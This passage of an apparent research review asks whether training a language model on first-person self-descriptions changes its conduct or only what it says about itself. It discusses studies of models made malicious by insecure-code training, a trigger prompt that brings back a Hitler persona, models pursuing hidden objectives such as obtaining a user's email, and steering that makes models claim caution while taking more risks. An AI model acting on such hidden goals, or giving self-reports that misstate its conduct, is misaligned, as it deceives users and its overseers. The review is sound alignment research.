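The two studies may disagree because nothing in Li and colleagues' training rewarded misuse of the rules. Explained values could help a model interpret a rule but still not outweigh a reward for ignoring it. The studies also gave different kinds of reasons. National advantage is an indirect reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a model could easily conclude that one small weapon won't affect it. Khursheed and colleagues used only one model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Their result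 should make developers less confident that explaining a rule will keep a model following it, but it doesn't refute the large difference that Li and colleagues found in two models.

There is also a little evidence on training text that appeals to character instead of duty. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) compares fine-tuning on constitutions based on duty, consequences, virtue and subordination. For each one, the researchers measured how distinctively it moved the model toward its own kind of ethics:

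distinctive shift = (shift toward its own kind) − (average shift toward the other three)

When the training examples covered only a narrow subject, such as harassment, this came to 37.5 points for duty, 33.9 for consequences, 3.7 for subordination and 3.4 for virtue. Virtue ethics is about what sort of person to be, so it is the closest of the four to "I am" data, and its examples had the least distinctive effect. But the score could also be low because the virtue examples moved the model toward several kinds of ethics at once, and the measure doesn't show which model behaved best. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that text about character always generalizes further than text about duties.

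### How a prompt can keep a trait from spreading

Inoculation prompting, a method for training a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw, provides the clearest evidence that instructions change what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of math questions in Spanish, all in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also answered other kinds of questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they trained with a prompt about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

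The training loss helps explain this. Its push toward a word is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word, so the push is weaker for more probable words. If the model gives a Spanish opening word a probability of 0.01 after an English question, the push is 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might already be 0.95, which leaves a push of only 0.05, so the model learns little more about using Spanish. Nothing in the prompt makes capitals more likely, so the push toward them is as strong as before. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

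The same method works on more serious traits, such as the malice that training on insecure code can produce. Tan and colleagues trained a model on such code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it was far less malicious elsewhere once they removed the prompt. A prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but one of similar length and style that didn't mention them did not. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts inoculate better when they bring out the trait more strongly before training.

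These prompts bear on the comparison between "I am" and "you should" because they describe the model rather than command it. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" plainly states an identity, and including it in the prompt made the model less likely to become malicious in general. A reply in which the model calls itself malicious would probably have the opposite effect, since training would make the model more likely to produce that claim. So the same description could strengthen or weaken a trait depending on whether the model learns to produce it or only reads it.

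Tan and colleagues also showed that a name can work this way once a model associates it with a habit. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when prompted with "You are Alice" and in Spanish when prompted with "You are Bob". Only after this training did prompts that relied on these associations prevent the habits from spreading. This supports the idea that a label such as "careful editor" works only through behavior the model already associates with it.

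Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset that leads models to identify as Hitler. During training, the researchers added a prompt asking for the kind of answer a well-known person from the 20th century might give. The models still learned the trait but tied it to that prompt. No model identified as Hitler without the prompt, but 90% of answers did with it, and some paraphrases of it also brought the identity back.

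A developer who wants to teach a good trait, by contrast, needs the model to show it without being told. Suppose every training conversation begins with "Admit when you are unsure" and continues with a candid answer. The instruction already makes candor likely, so the examples may teach the model to be candid when told to and change little otherwise. Self-perception theory similarly suggests that people who act under orders are less likely to infer their own attitudes from what they did.

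Some developers already avoid this by deleting the instruction, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their system prompt about ethics. They also describe the reverse of inoculation, which pairs a prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals with a highly ethical answer. They write that training on such pairs lowers misconduct more, as one would expect if the prompt makes good behavior less likely and so leaves more to correct in training.

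The instruction probably has to be in the model's context while it learns from the example. Khursheed and colleagues cite a finding that documents calling it acceptable to cheat on tasks don't prevent a model from becoming more broadly misaligned once it learns to cheat. These documents express a similar idea to an inoculation prompt, but the model is trained on them earlier, not alongside the cheating.

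### What matters more than the pronoun

In ordinary training data, "I am" sentences are usually in the model's replies and "you should" sentences are in the prompt. A direct comparison of two such datasets would probably show a larger effect for "I am", even if the wording made no difference. The model would be trained to produce the self-descriptions but not the instructions. An instruction in the prompt can also keep the demonstrations from changing how the model behaves in general.

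The evidence therefore supports moving a trait out of the prompt more than changing the pronoun used to describe it. A developer could train on replies that state a duty in the model's own voice, such as "I should check this date before I answer". These might work as well as "I am someone who checks dates", and no study rules this out. A system prompt that says "You are careful with facts" could limit the trait as much as one that says "Be careful with facts", since the prompts that worked in Tan and colleagues' experiments were mostly descriptions.

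"I am" data could still have a real advantage. First-person text might help a model apply a description to itself, which models trained on documents about Claude only partly did. The effect could also depend on the trait, because a habit like speaking Spanish needs no explanation, while honesty under pressure requires judging what counts as deception. But a model can pick up harmful habits from stories about strangers, and it can become less malicious after training with a prompt that calls it evil. Given those results, a developer has little reason to expect that rewriting "you should" as "I am" will change behavior much if the sentences' placement and the surrounding examples stay the same.

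## Do a model's self-reports and its conduct share a cause?

A developer might train a model to reply, "I always admit when I am unsure." If the internal state that produces this sentence also affects how the model answers a question about an obscure treaty, training the sentence should change that answer too. But the model may instead store the sentence only as a response to questions about its character, and keep inventing treaty dates. The view that self-descriptions change conduct depends on a shared state, while the view that they mainly change what the model says assumes separate states. The third view allows for either, because examples could create a link that descriptions alone did not.

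Even if a model's self-reports and conduct depend on the same internal state, training the self-reports may not change the conduct, just as repainting a thermometer's dial doesn't warm the room. Most experiments on this question train a model's conduct and check whether its self-reports change. A developer who trains on self-descriptions is relying on the reverse effect, in which changing the self-reports changes the conduct.

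### Models that could describe what they had learned to do

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, had GPT-4o write 500 questions with two options each, such as a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. They trained one copy of the model to always choose the riskier option and another to always choose the safer one. The training text avoided words such as "risk", so neither copy could learn a description of itself from it.

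They then asked each model for one word describing its attitude to risk. The copy trained on risky choices output "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The copy trained on safe choices always output "cautious". GPT-4o without this training most often output "balanced".

In a less direct test, Betley and colleagues told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked it what photosynthesis is. The copy trained on risky choices was more likely to answer in German, so it could use the description as well as recite it. They also trained a model on long conversations in which it steers the user into saying a secret word, such as "ring". Afterward, the model could report that this was its goal, although no training conversation mentioned a goal.

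These self-reports must come from something the model learned while making choices, but what it learned may not have been about itself. When Betley and colleagues asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the answers also moved toward the trained behavior, though less than the self-reports did. This shift almost disappeared after they added examples of six other people choosing as the untrained model would, even for people who were not in those examples. The original training apparently gave the model a general leaning toward risk, and the added examples tied that leaning to "you".

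A small study posted to a forum in 2026 found a similar link for harmful behavior. The researchers trained models from the GPT-4.1 family on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then trained them back on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 and then fell to 0.19. Across 15 model versions, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. But the two smaller models often stayed more harmful than they had been originally after their self-ratings had dropped, so a developer relying on the ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

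### One push behind several answers

A low-rank adapter could produce such a link in a simple way. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a. When activity h enters the part of the network that has the adapter, the adapter adds

γ(a · h)b

to the output. Since a · h is just one number, the adapter always pushes along the same line b, and only the strength and sign of the push depend on the text. If the push is about equally strong for a question about lotteries and a question about the model's character, it will affect both answers.

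*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that one rank-1 adapter on one layer is enough to make a model report a behavior it has learned. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's activity for every input. The vector recovered the fine-tuned behavior, including the self-reports.

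A constant push can't explain conduct that appears only under certain conditions, such as after a code word. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* notes that the link between conduct and self-reports weakens in such cases. Betley and colleagues' models sometimes correctly reported that they had a hidden trigger, but they couldn't produce an example of it.

Wu and colleagues looked for a shared internal cause in the models they had trained on reactions to everyday events. For each belief, they measured how training had changed the model's internal activity on the 12 questionnaire items that asked for an immediate thought, the kind of reply the model had trained on. They then added that change to the untrained model at a single layer. The untrained model began to favor the belief on the other kinds of question too, including those about coping and memory. The largest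 shifts were 30% to 60% of the size of those from training. The method worked in 7 of the 9 combinations of layer and strength they tried in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 5 of 9 in two other models.

They also removed the part of each adapter's weights that was specific to its belief. In Llama, the trained belief's share of the choices with the matching tone fell from 51.1% to 44.8%, a loss of about a third of its excess over chance (33.3%). Removing the part specific to another belief with the same tone lowered the share only to 49.9%.

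A single direction therefore accounts for part of the belief's spread from one kind of answer to others. But all of these results come from the questionnaire, whose answers are all things that a model might say about itself. There is good evidence that several kinds of statement share a cause, but weaker evidence that the same cause produces "I don't know" on a factual quiz.

### Moving the words without the deeds

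Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the link between self-reports and conduct most directly. They added the same steering vector to a model while it filled in questionnaires and, separately, while it played two games of chance. In one game the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other it decides how far to pump up a balloon that could burst. If one internal trait governs both self-reports and conduct, a vector that makes the model call itself a risk-taker should also make it turn over more cards.

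Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from four sources and tested them in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the median effects in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on risk taken in the games | Effect on self-reported risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
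| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 on a risk questionnaire, 6.9 on a personality test |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors built from descriptions most closely resemble training on "I am" sentences. They changed what the models said about themselves but had no detectable effect on what the models did in any of 40 tests. Applying them more strongly didn't produce one. Vectors built from instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and conduct, but most of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed these and other surface cues, only 32% of the effect on conduct remained.

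Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector B that changed behavior with a vector S that changed self-reports:

v ∝ (1 − β)B ± βS

With a plus sign, the models' self-reports and conduct moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so the models could claim to be cautious while taking more risks. Moving them in opposite directions should have been much harder if a single state had controlled both.

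These results seem to contradict those of Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on choices greatly changed its self-reports. The variety of the choices may explain the difference. The vectors built from a model's choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game, so they probably captured how to play that game more than any general taste for risk. Betley and colleagues' 500 questions covered money, cars, pencils and other prizes, and a general taste for risk would fit the choices on all of them.

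Steering also differs from training because a vector built from a description can use only the links a model already has, while training might create new ones. The games were also forced choices, because the researchers read the model's decision from the probabilities of its possible answers. Still, the results are strong evidence that small models don't already have a link between calling themselves risk-takers and taking risks.

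### How the link can form

Whether such a connection exists can depend on how long training has gone on. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make decisions for 100 fictional characters. In one example, Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other attributes. Each character has hidden weights p₁ to p₅ and prefers the option x with the higher score

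U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100.

After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the correct weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights accurately, and it learned to report them without any training on self-reports. Smaller Qwen models chose just as well by the end but never reported their weights accurately.

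Atkinson and colleagues then compared 64 models that all chose well, only half of which reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify any single model with confidence.

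Another test supports the idea that the accurate models used the same weights for both tasks. The researchers switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

Where the change occurred in the network also mattered. In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered most for choices were in later layers than those that mattered most for reports. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, it reported its weights much better than when they trained later layers too. This pattern fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last layers. Training on "I am" sentences might likewise affect conduct only if it changes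 layers that the model also uses to act, although nobody has tested this.

Accurate reports alone would not have shown a common cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that, in an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then retrieved when asked. The comparison of weights makes this less likely for the accurate models as a group, but an individual model could still describe itself correctly by retrieving stored facts. The preferences also belonged to fictional characters.

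### Asking a model to predict itself

Self-reports and conduct seem only weakly linked in ordinary assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict their own behavior in nine existing evaluations. In one, the model answers a question correctly, the user disagrees, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. They measured this separately for many school and university subjects, so accurate self-predictions should identify the subjects on which the model gives in most.

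The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, for twelve model versions from six companies.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with measured conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same, but about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
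| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | +0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved predictions of a model's conduct, but asking about the model itself did not. Each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own conduct and 0.25 with other models' conduct. Larger models' self-reports were no more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer from a general picture of AI assistants, which they could have learned from text about assistants.

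Models did predict lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 points on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Some denied the behavior altogether. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time on every subject. A constant answer like this counts as a correlation of zero, so the +0.04 correlation partly reflects denial, not only ignorance. When the researchers instead asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior, the correlation rose to +0.22.

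Betley and colleagues pushed two copies of a model in opposite directions and compared them, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in which situations it behaves worse. A constant push toward giving in could raise both a model's real rate of giving in and its stated rate on every subject, even if the model could not correctly report whether it gives in more on history or on physics. The weak correlations therefore don't rule out a shared cause for a broad tendency, but they make it unlikely that self-reports are based on the details of how the model acts.

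Other comparisons within a single model also give little evidence that self-reports match behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, when a model agreed more strongly with one statement about a trait than with another, it did not consistently act more on the statement it favored in the matching scenarios. For several traits, it acted on that statement less. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a given model's Big Five self-reports had almost no relation to its behavior.

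The same experiments showed that a self-report can affect conduct even without a shared cause. Giving a self-report first changed the model's later behavior in the same session, even when the report was unrelated to that behavior. The model's earlier answer becomes part of the text it responds to. A model trained to describe itself as careful might therefore act more carefully after saying so, but not in a conversation where the subject never comes up.

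### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know how they behave, developers could train them on accurate descriptions of their behavior. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They showed a model several yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes" to. They then trained it to reply with its measured count, such as 83, which is an accurate first-person self-description.

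The test checked whether the model could predict its own tendency to say yes on new kinds of question. This tendency is how much more often the model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". The first three columns of figures are correlations with the model's predictions.

| Model | Before training | After, with its new conduct | After, with its old conduct | Change in conduct |
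|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

The last column is what Blandfort and Pawar call the fixed-point problem. Training a model on a record of its conduct changes the conduct, so the record is out of date as soon as training ends. One could measure the model again, train on the new record and repeat. The process would be finished only on reaching a model M for which

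G(M) = M

where G(M) is the result of training the original model on a record of M's conduct. Gemma was nearly there after one round.

In Blandfort and Pawar's results, Llama's predictions about itself fit its new conduct better than its old conduct, which seems to count against their claim that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Its predictions and conduct seem to have changed together, as they would if they shared a cause, although the figure for new conduct comes from a smaller sample. Qwen's predictions fit its old conduct better, so Qwen looks more like a model that stored a record of that conduct.

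Training on self-descriptions changed how these models behaved, but the change may just be a side effect of fine-tuning. The models can't have changed to match the descriptions, because the numbers were already accurate and matching them would have required no change. A comparison model trained on another model's numbers would have helped test for a side effect, but Blandfort and Pawar didn't train one.

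The self-knowledge the models gained was also narrow. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but it got no better at saying how it tends to behave across situations. They hypothesize that the network already represents its next reply while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the self-report. How often the model behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations isn't represented while it processes a single prompt, so the model can only memorize it.

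### Sentences the model would say anyway

Whether or not a model's self-reports and conduct share a cause, training on a sentence can't change much if the model would have produced it anyway. Training raises the score of each correct word in proportion to 1 minus the word's probability, which in this case is close to zero. Most chat models will already say that they try to be honest, so a developer who trains on thousands of such statements may mostly be teaching the model a particular phrasing.

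In *Spilling the Beans*, for example, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answers an easy factual question, wrongly half the time, and then replies honestly when the user asks whether the answer was true. The researchers then gave the model a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The trained model nearly always admitted to having a secret objective, whereas the original model, given the same test, always denied it. In response to follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

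They then repeated the training with the wrong answers still in the conversations, but trained the model only on the honest replies that followed. This time it revealed no details on any of the four tasks, and it admitted to having a secret objective much less often on two of them. GPT-4.1 had already given the honest reply about 99% of the time, so there was almost nothing for it to learn.

Training on the wrong answers seems to have allowed the honest replies to have an effect. When Li, Phuong and Tan trained a model only on the first answers, half of them wrong, its later honesty about them fell to 72%. If that roughly matches the probability of an honest reply, the push toward honesty rose from 0.01 to 0.28.

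After the full training, the model pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before, but then confessed. The training changed the model's self-reports without changing the conduct they described, even in long tasks with tools that were very different from anything in the training data.

Training that requires a bigger change from the model doesn't guarantee a better result, however. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared training GPT-4.1 to admit errors it really makes with training it to admit errors it would never make. The model trained on errors it would never make was far more likely to reveal a secret objective. One might expect the opposite, since the model presumably believes its own errors and has more reason to defend them. How strongly it believed them also made little difference, as versions trained on errors it made 13% of the time and 65% of the time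 did about equally well.

The model trained on errors that were not its own became more honest about itself but much less accurate on factual questions. It gave wrong answers to 48% of new questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors.

A 2026 forum post offers weak evidence that training a model to give safe-sounding answers about itself can repair its conduct. For a small course project, the experimenter trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code and then on such answers, hoping to produce a model that only sounded safe. The post reports that the second stage instead restored the model's good behavior. But it gives no measurements for this attempt, and it doesn't compare the safe-sounding answers with other harmless text, which might have worked as well. The project's measure of harm was also poor. A model trained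 only on secure code scored 72.8 out of 100, slightly worse than the 70.9 of a later model that was supposed to be secretly harmful. The experiment is worth repeating with better measures.

### Which traits appear to share a cause

Self-reports and conduct are most likely to share a cause when both reflect a broad leaning that pushes a model the same way in almost every situation, such as a taste for risk, a general malice or a sense of being incapable. One direction in the network can produce much of such a leaning, and when training changes the leaning, self-reports tend to change too. Even for these leanings, there is much stronger evidence that changing a model's conduct changes its self-reports than that the reverse happens. In Kocielnik and colleagues' models, self-reports about risk were not linked to risk-taking before training.

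A model's self-reports and its conduct are much less likely to share a cause when the trait depends on the situation. A model has no obvious way to detect that it gives in to users more on history than on physics, so it bases its self-report on what it knows about AI assistants. The same is true of conduct that appears only after a trigger. If developers have already taught a model to claim or deny a trait, such as being honest or never causing harm, its self-report is likely to be a stock answer that further training on the same words will hardly change.

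Admitting uncertainty belongs partly to both groups. A general hesitancy could affect both how a model describes itself and how often it says "I don't know". Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models were hesitant even about questions they could answer. A candid model would express doubt about an obscure treaty and confidence about the capital of France. Training on "I always admit when I am unsure" could make a model more hesitant about both without making it better at telling which questions it can answer.

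## An experiment that would separate the two effects

A researcher could find out whether self-descriptions change behavior by training copies of one model on different texts about admitting uncertainty, then counting how often each copy invents an answer. Invented answers are easy to count because the researcher can write questions that nobody can answer. "In what year did Velmar and Ostrin sign the Treaty of Hessick?" has no correct answer if all three names are made up, so a model that replies with a year has invented it. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on unanswerable questions, where the right response is to decline or point out the problem.

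The test also needs ordinary questions that the untrained model reliably gets right, to catch a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. If A is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model admits it doesn't know, and B is the share of answerable ones on which it says the same, then

discrimination = A − B

If training raises A from 30% to 40% and B from 5% to 15%, the difference stays at 25 points. The model has only become more hesitant, like Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models.

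The untrained model's behavior should also leave room for change. Baines and colleagues set the prices in their dispatch task so that a model without the special documents chose each kind of crew about equally often. If a model already rejects nearly every invented treaty, the researcher can make the treaties more believable, for instance by linking them to two real towns.

### Five training sets

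Each training set would have about 1,000 varied exchanges, with the same average length and the same range of historical topics. One exchange from each might be:

| Training set | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-framed | "What do you do when you don't know a date?" | "I am someone who says so when I don't know." |
| Instruction-framed | "What do you do when you don't know a date?" | "I should say so when I don't know." |
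| Third-person document | "Write a line for a magazine profile of this assistant." | "The assistant says so when it doesn't know." |
| Demonstration | "When did Velmar and Ostrin make peace?" | "I don't know. I haven't heard of either place." |
| Neutral | "How do you write dates?" | "I put the day before the month." |

The identity and instruction sets must have the same speaker and format, because Wu and colleagues found that moving sentences out of the model's own replies weakens their effect. In this experiment, the model gives both sentences in answer to the same question, so any difference in their effects comes from whether they present the trait as a fact about the model or as a duty.

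The magazine line is also part of a reply, so comparing it with the identity set tests whether it matters that the model describes itself in the first person. Another version could use plain documents with no user, as developers do in midtraining, but that would also change the format.

The demonstration set shows how much ordinary examples can change behavior, so the other sets can be judged against it. It has to include answerable questions with correct answers, or the model could learn to answer every question by saying it doesn't know. The identity set must not contain any question that the model declines to answer. Hao and Ho had a separate AI model review all of their training pairs for unwanted content, and the same check would work here. It should cover any written reasoning in the training data, since the model could learn to decline from that too.

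The neutral set shows how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself, which can be a large share. When Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose replies expressing the belief "worthy" 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on "worthy" replies added only another 5 to 17 points.

### Four tests, before and after training

The researcher would run all four levels of measurement on the untrained model and on every trained version:

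- **Self-report:** The model says, in response to many differently worded questions, whether it admits when it doesn't know. It also answers the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the comparison used in *Strangers to Themselves*, in case training has only made it more flattering about AI.
- **Forced choice:** The model reads that a user wants the date of an invented treaty and picks one of several replies, listed in varying order.
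- **Unrelated task:** The model writes its own answers to unanswerable and answerable questions on subjects that the training text never mentions, such as fish or football.
- **Action with tools:** The model works as an agent that has to complete a client report with a missing figure. It can leave a gap and explain it, or invent a number.

The agent might also delete the whole row, which is neither being candid nor inventing something, so the researcher should count it separately. Baines and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their fictional programming language. Models solved more of the problems designed around certain rules by finding ways around those rules, even though the improvement looked like evidence that they were using them.

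Each test should start a new conversation, because a self-report can affect what the model does next. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, models answered questions about what they intended to do in a task and then did the task. On three of the four tasks, stated intentions and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 when both were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for most models.

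### How the task changes the answer

Using only one of these tests could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models compare 72 possible donation recipients and say which they preferred. When the models advised users where to donate in separate conversations, their advice closely matched these preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

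Slama and colleagues then gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relation. On harder tasks with tools, none of the five did detectably better for the entities they preferred. That test covered only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

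So the same preferences seem to determine behavior in one task and hardly matter in another. Asking for donation advice is nearly the same as asking about preferences, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. A forced choice about an invented treaty is similarly close to the sentence "I say so when I don't know". Answers to it could change a great deal while the client reports stay the same.

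Correlations can also make a tiny effect look large. For one of the five models, preference and reading accuracy had a correlation of 0.64, but accuracy was 89.5% for the most preferred entities and 88.9% for the least preferred. The researcher should therefore report how many more invented answers the model avoids, as well as whether the change is statistically significant. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports another gap between preferences and behavior, in models whose choices were so consistent that a single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the choices not used to compute it.

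### How the answer options change it

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, kept the subject the same and changed only the permitted answers. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by choosing between them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking from direct questions and its ranking from dilemmas had a correlation of about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then allowed "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the direct questions and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 because only the firmer preferences still counted. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Those models seldom committed to an action, so the dilemma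 ranking was based on few choices.

The answer options also affected whether more capable models looked more consistent. Among 16 models, the correlation between capability and consistency was −0.2 with forced choices, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.58 when only the direct questions allowed a neutral answer.

This matters more for admitting uncertainty than for most traits, because offering "I can't say" as an option suggests to the model the behavior that the researcher wants to count. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has two question prompts, one that simply asks for an answer and one that tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain. The researcher should use both but treat the plain prompt as the main test, because the other prompt's instruction to be candid could make all five trained versions candid and hide any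 difference between them.

Software that repeats a question until it gets a usable answer would also spoil the test, because the responses it discards would be the most important ones for measuring candor. Slama and colleagues' program tried a question up to 100 times, which was reasonable for their purpose, and they analyzed the refusals separately.

### Later examples and a price for candor

On the third view, self-descriptions work by changing what a model learns from examples, so the experiment needs a second stage of training. The researcher would train a copy of each version on the same ambiguous examples, in which the model says "I don't know" only to questions about obscure treaties. These replies fit a general honesty and also a narrow habit of avoiding treaties. The test is how the model then answers questions about fish. The contribution of the self-descriptions to what it learned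 is

extra effect = (identity with examples − neutral with examples) − (identity alone − neutral alone)

where each term is the share of unanswerable questions on which that version admits it doesn't know.

The researcher would also train another copy of each version on conflicting examples, in which the model confidently invents answers. In Baines and colleagues' study, a 2% share of conflicting examples was enough to reverse the model's choices, so the researcher could start with that share in an otherwise ordinary set of conversations and increase it. Repeating the self-report test afterward would show whether the model still claims to be candid.

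Some of the tests should also penalize candor. In the client-report task, leaving a gap could carry no penalty, require an extra round of work, or cause the checker to reject the report. All versions should face the same penalties, since even the neutral one will probably leave fewer gaps as the penalties increase.

The three views make different predictions for the identity-framed version, compared with the neutral version at the same stage:

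| Test | Self-descriptions change conduct | They mainly change what the model says | They shape what it learns from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Much higher | Much higher | Much higher |
| Conduct, no further training | Higher | About the same | About the same or slightly higher |
| Conduct after ambiguous examples | Higher by a similar amount | About the same | Much higher |
| Conduct after conflicting examples | Still somewhat higher | About the same | About the same |
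| Conduct when candor is costly | Higher | About the same | Higher only after ambiguous examples |

The self-report row is the same for all three, so only the conduct rows can distinguish them. Comparing the identity and instruction sets separately tests whether "I am" has a special effect on conduct, as being called tidy did in the classroom experiment. If it does, the identity-framed version should do better than the instruction-framed one. If the two do equally well, the wording doesn't matter much, even if both change conduct a great deal.

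### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Before training on the identity set, the model claims to admit uncertainty in 40% of 400 self-report trials, and afterward in 90%. On 400 unanswerable questions, it admits that it doesn't know 30% of the time before training and 40% afterward. The ratio of the changes is

(40 − 30) / (90 − 40) = 10 / 50 = 0.2

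so conduct changed one-fifth as much as self-reports did. The standard error of the change in conduct is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 400) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 ± 7 points. The true change could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, and the ratio from about 0.07 to 0.33.

Without the neutral version for comparison, the self-descriptions seem to have had a small effect on conduct and a large one on what the model says. If the neutral version admits uncertainty 34% of the time, the difference between the two trained versions is 6 ± 7 points, and fine-tuning on any text might explain the whole improvement.

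The ratio is a convenient summary but a poor measure by itself. If the model already claimed to be candid 95% of the time, its self-reports could rise by at most 5 points. A 2-point rise in self-reports and a 10-point rise in conduct would then give a ratio of 5, which would mean very little. Both changes should appear alongside the ratio.

### Counting training runs as well as trials

The ±7 points account for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for differences between training runs with different seeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the precision of a model evaluation, but even a very precise measurement of one trained model can't show how a model trained with another seed would have turned out.

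*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe that differed only in the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one language task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five seeds (a variance of 18.2).

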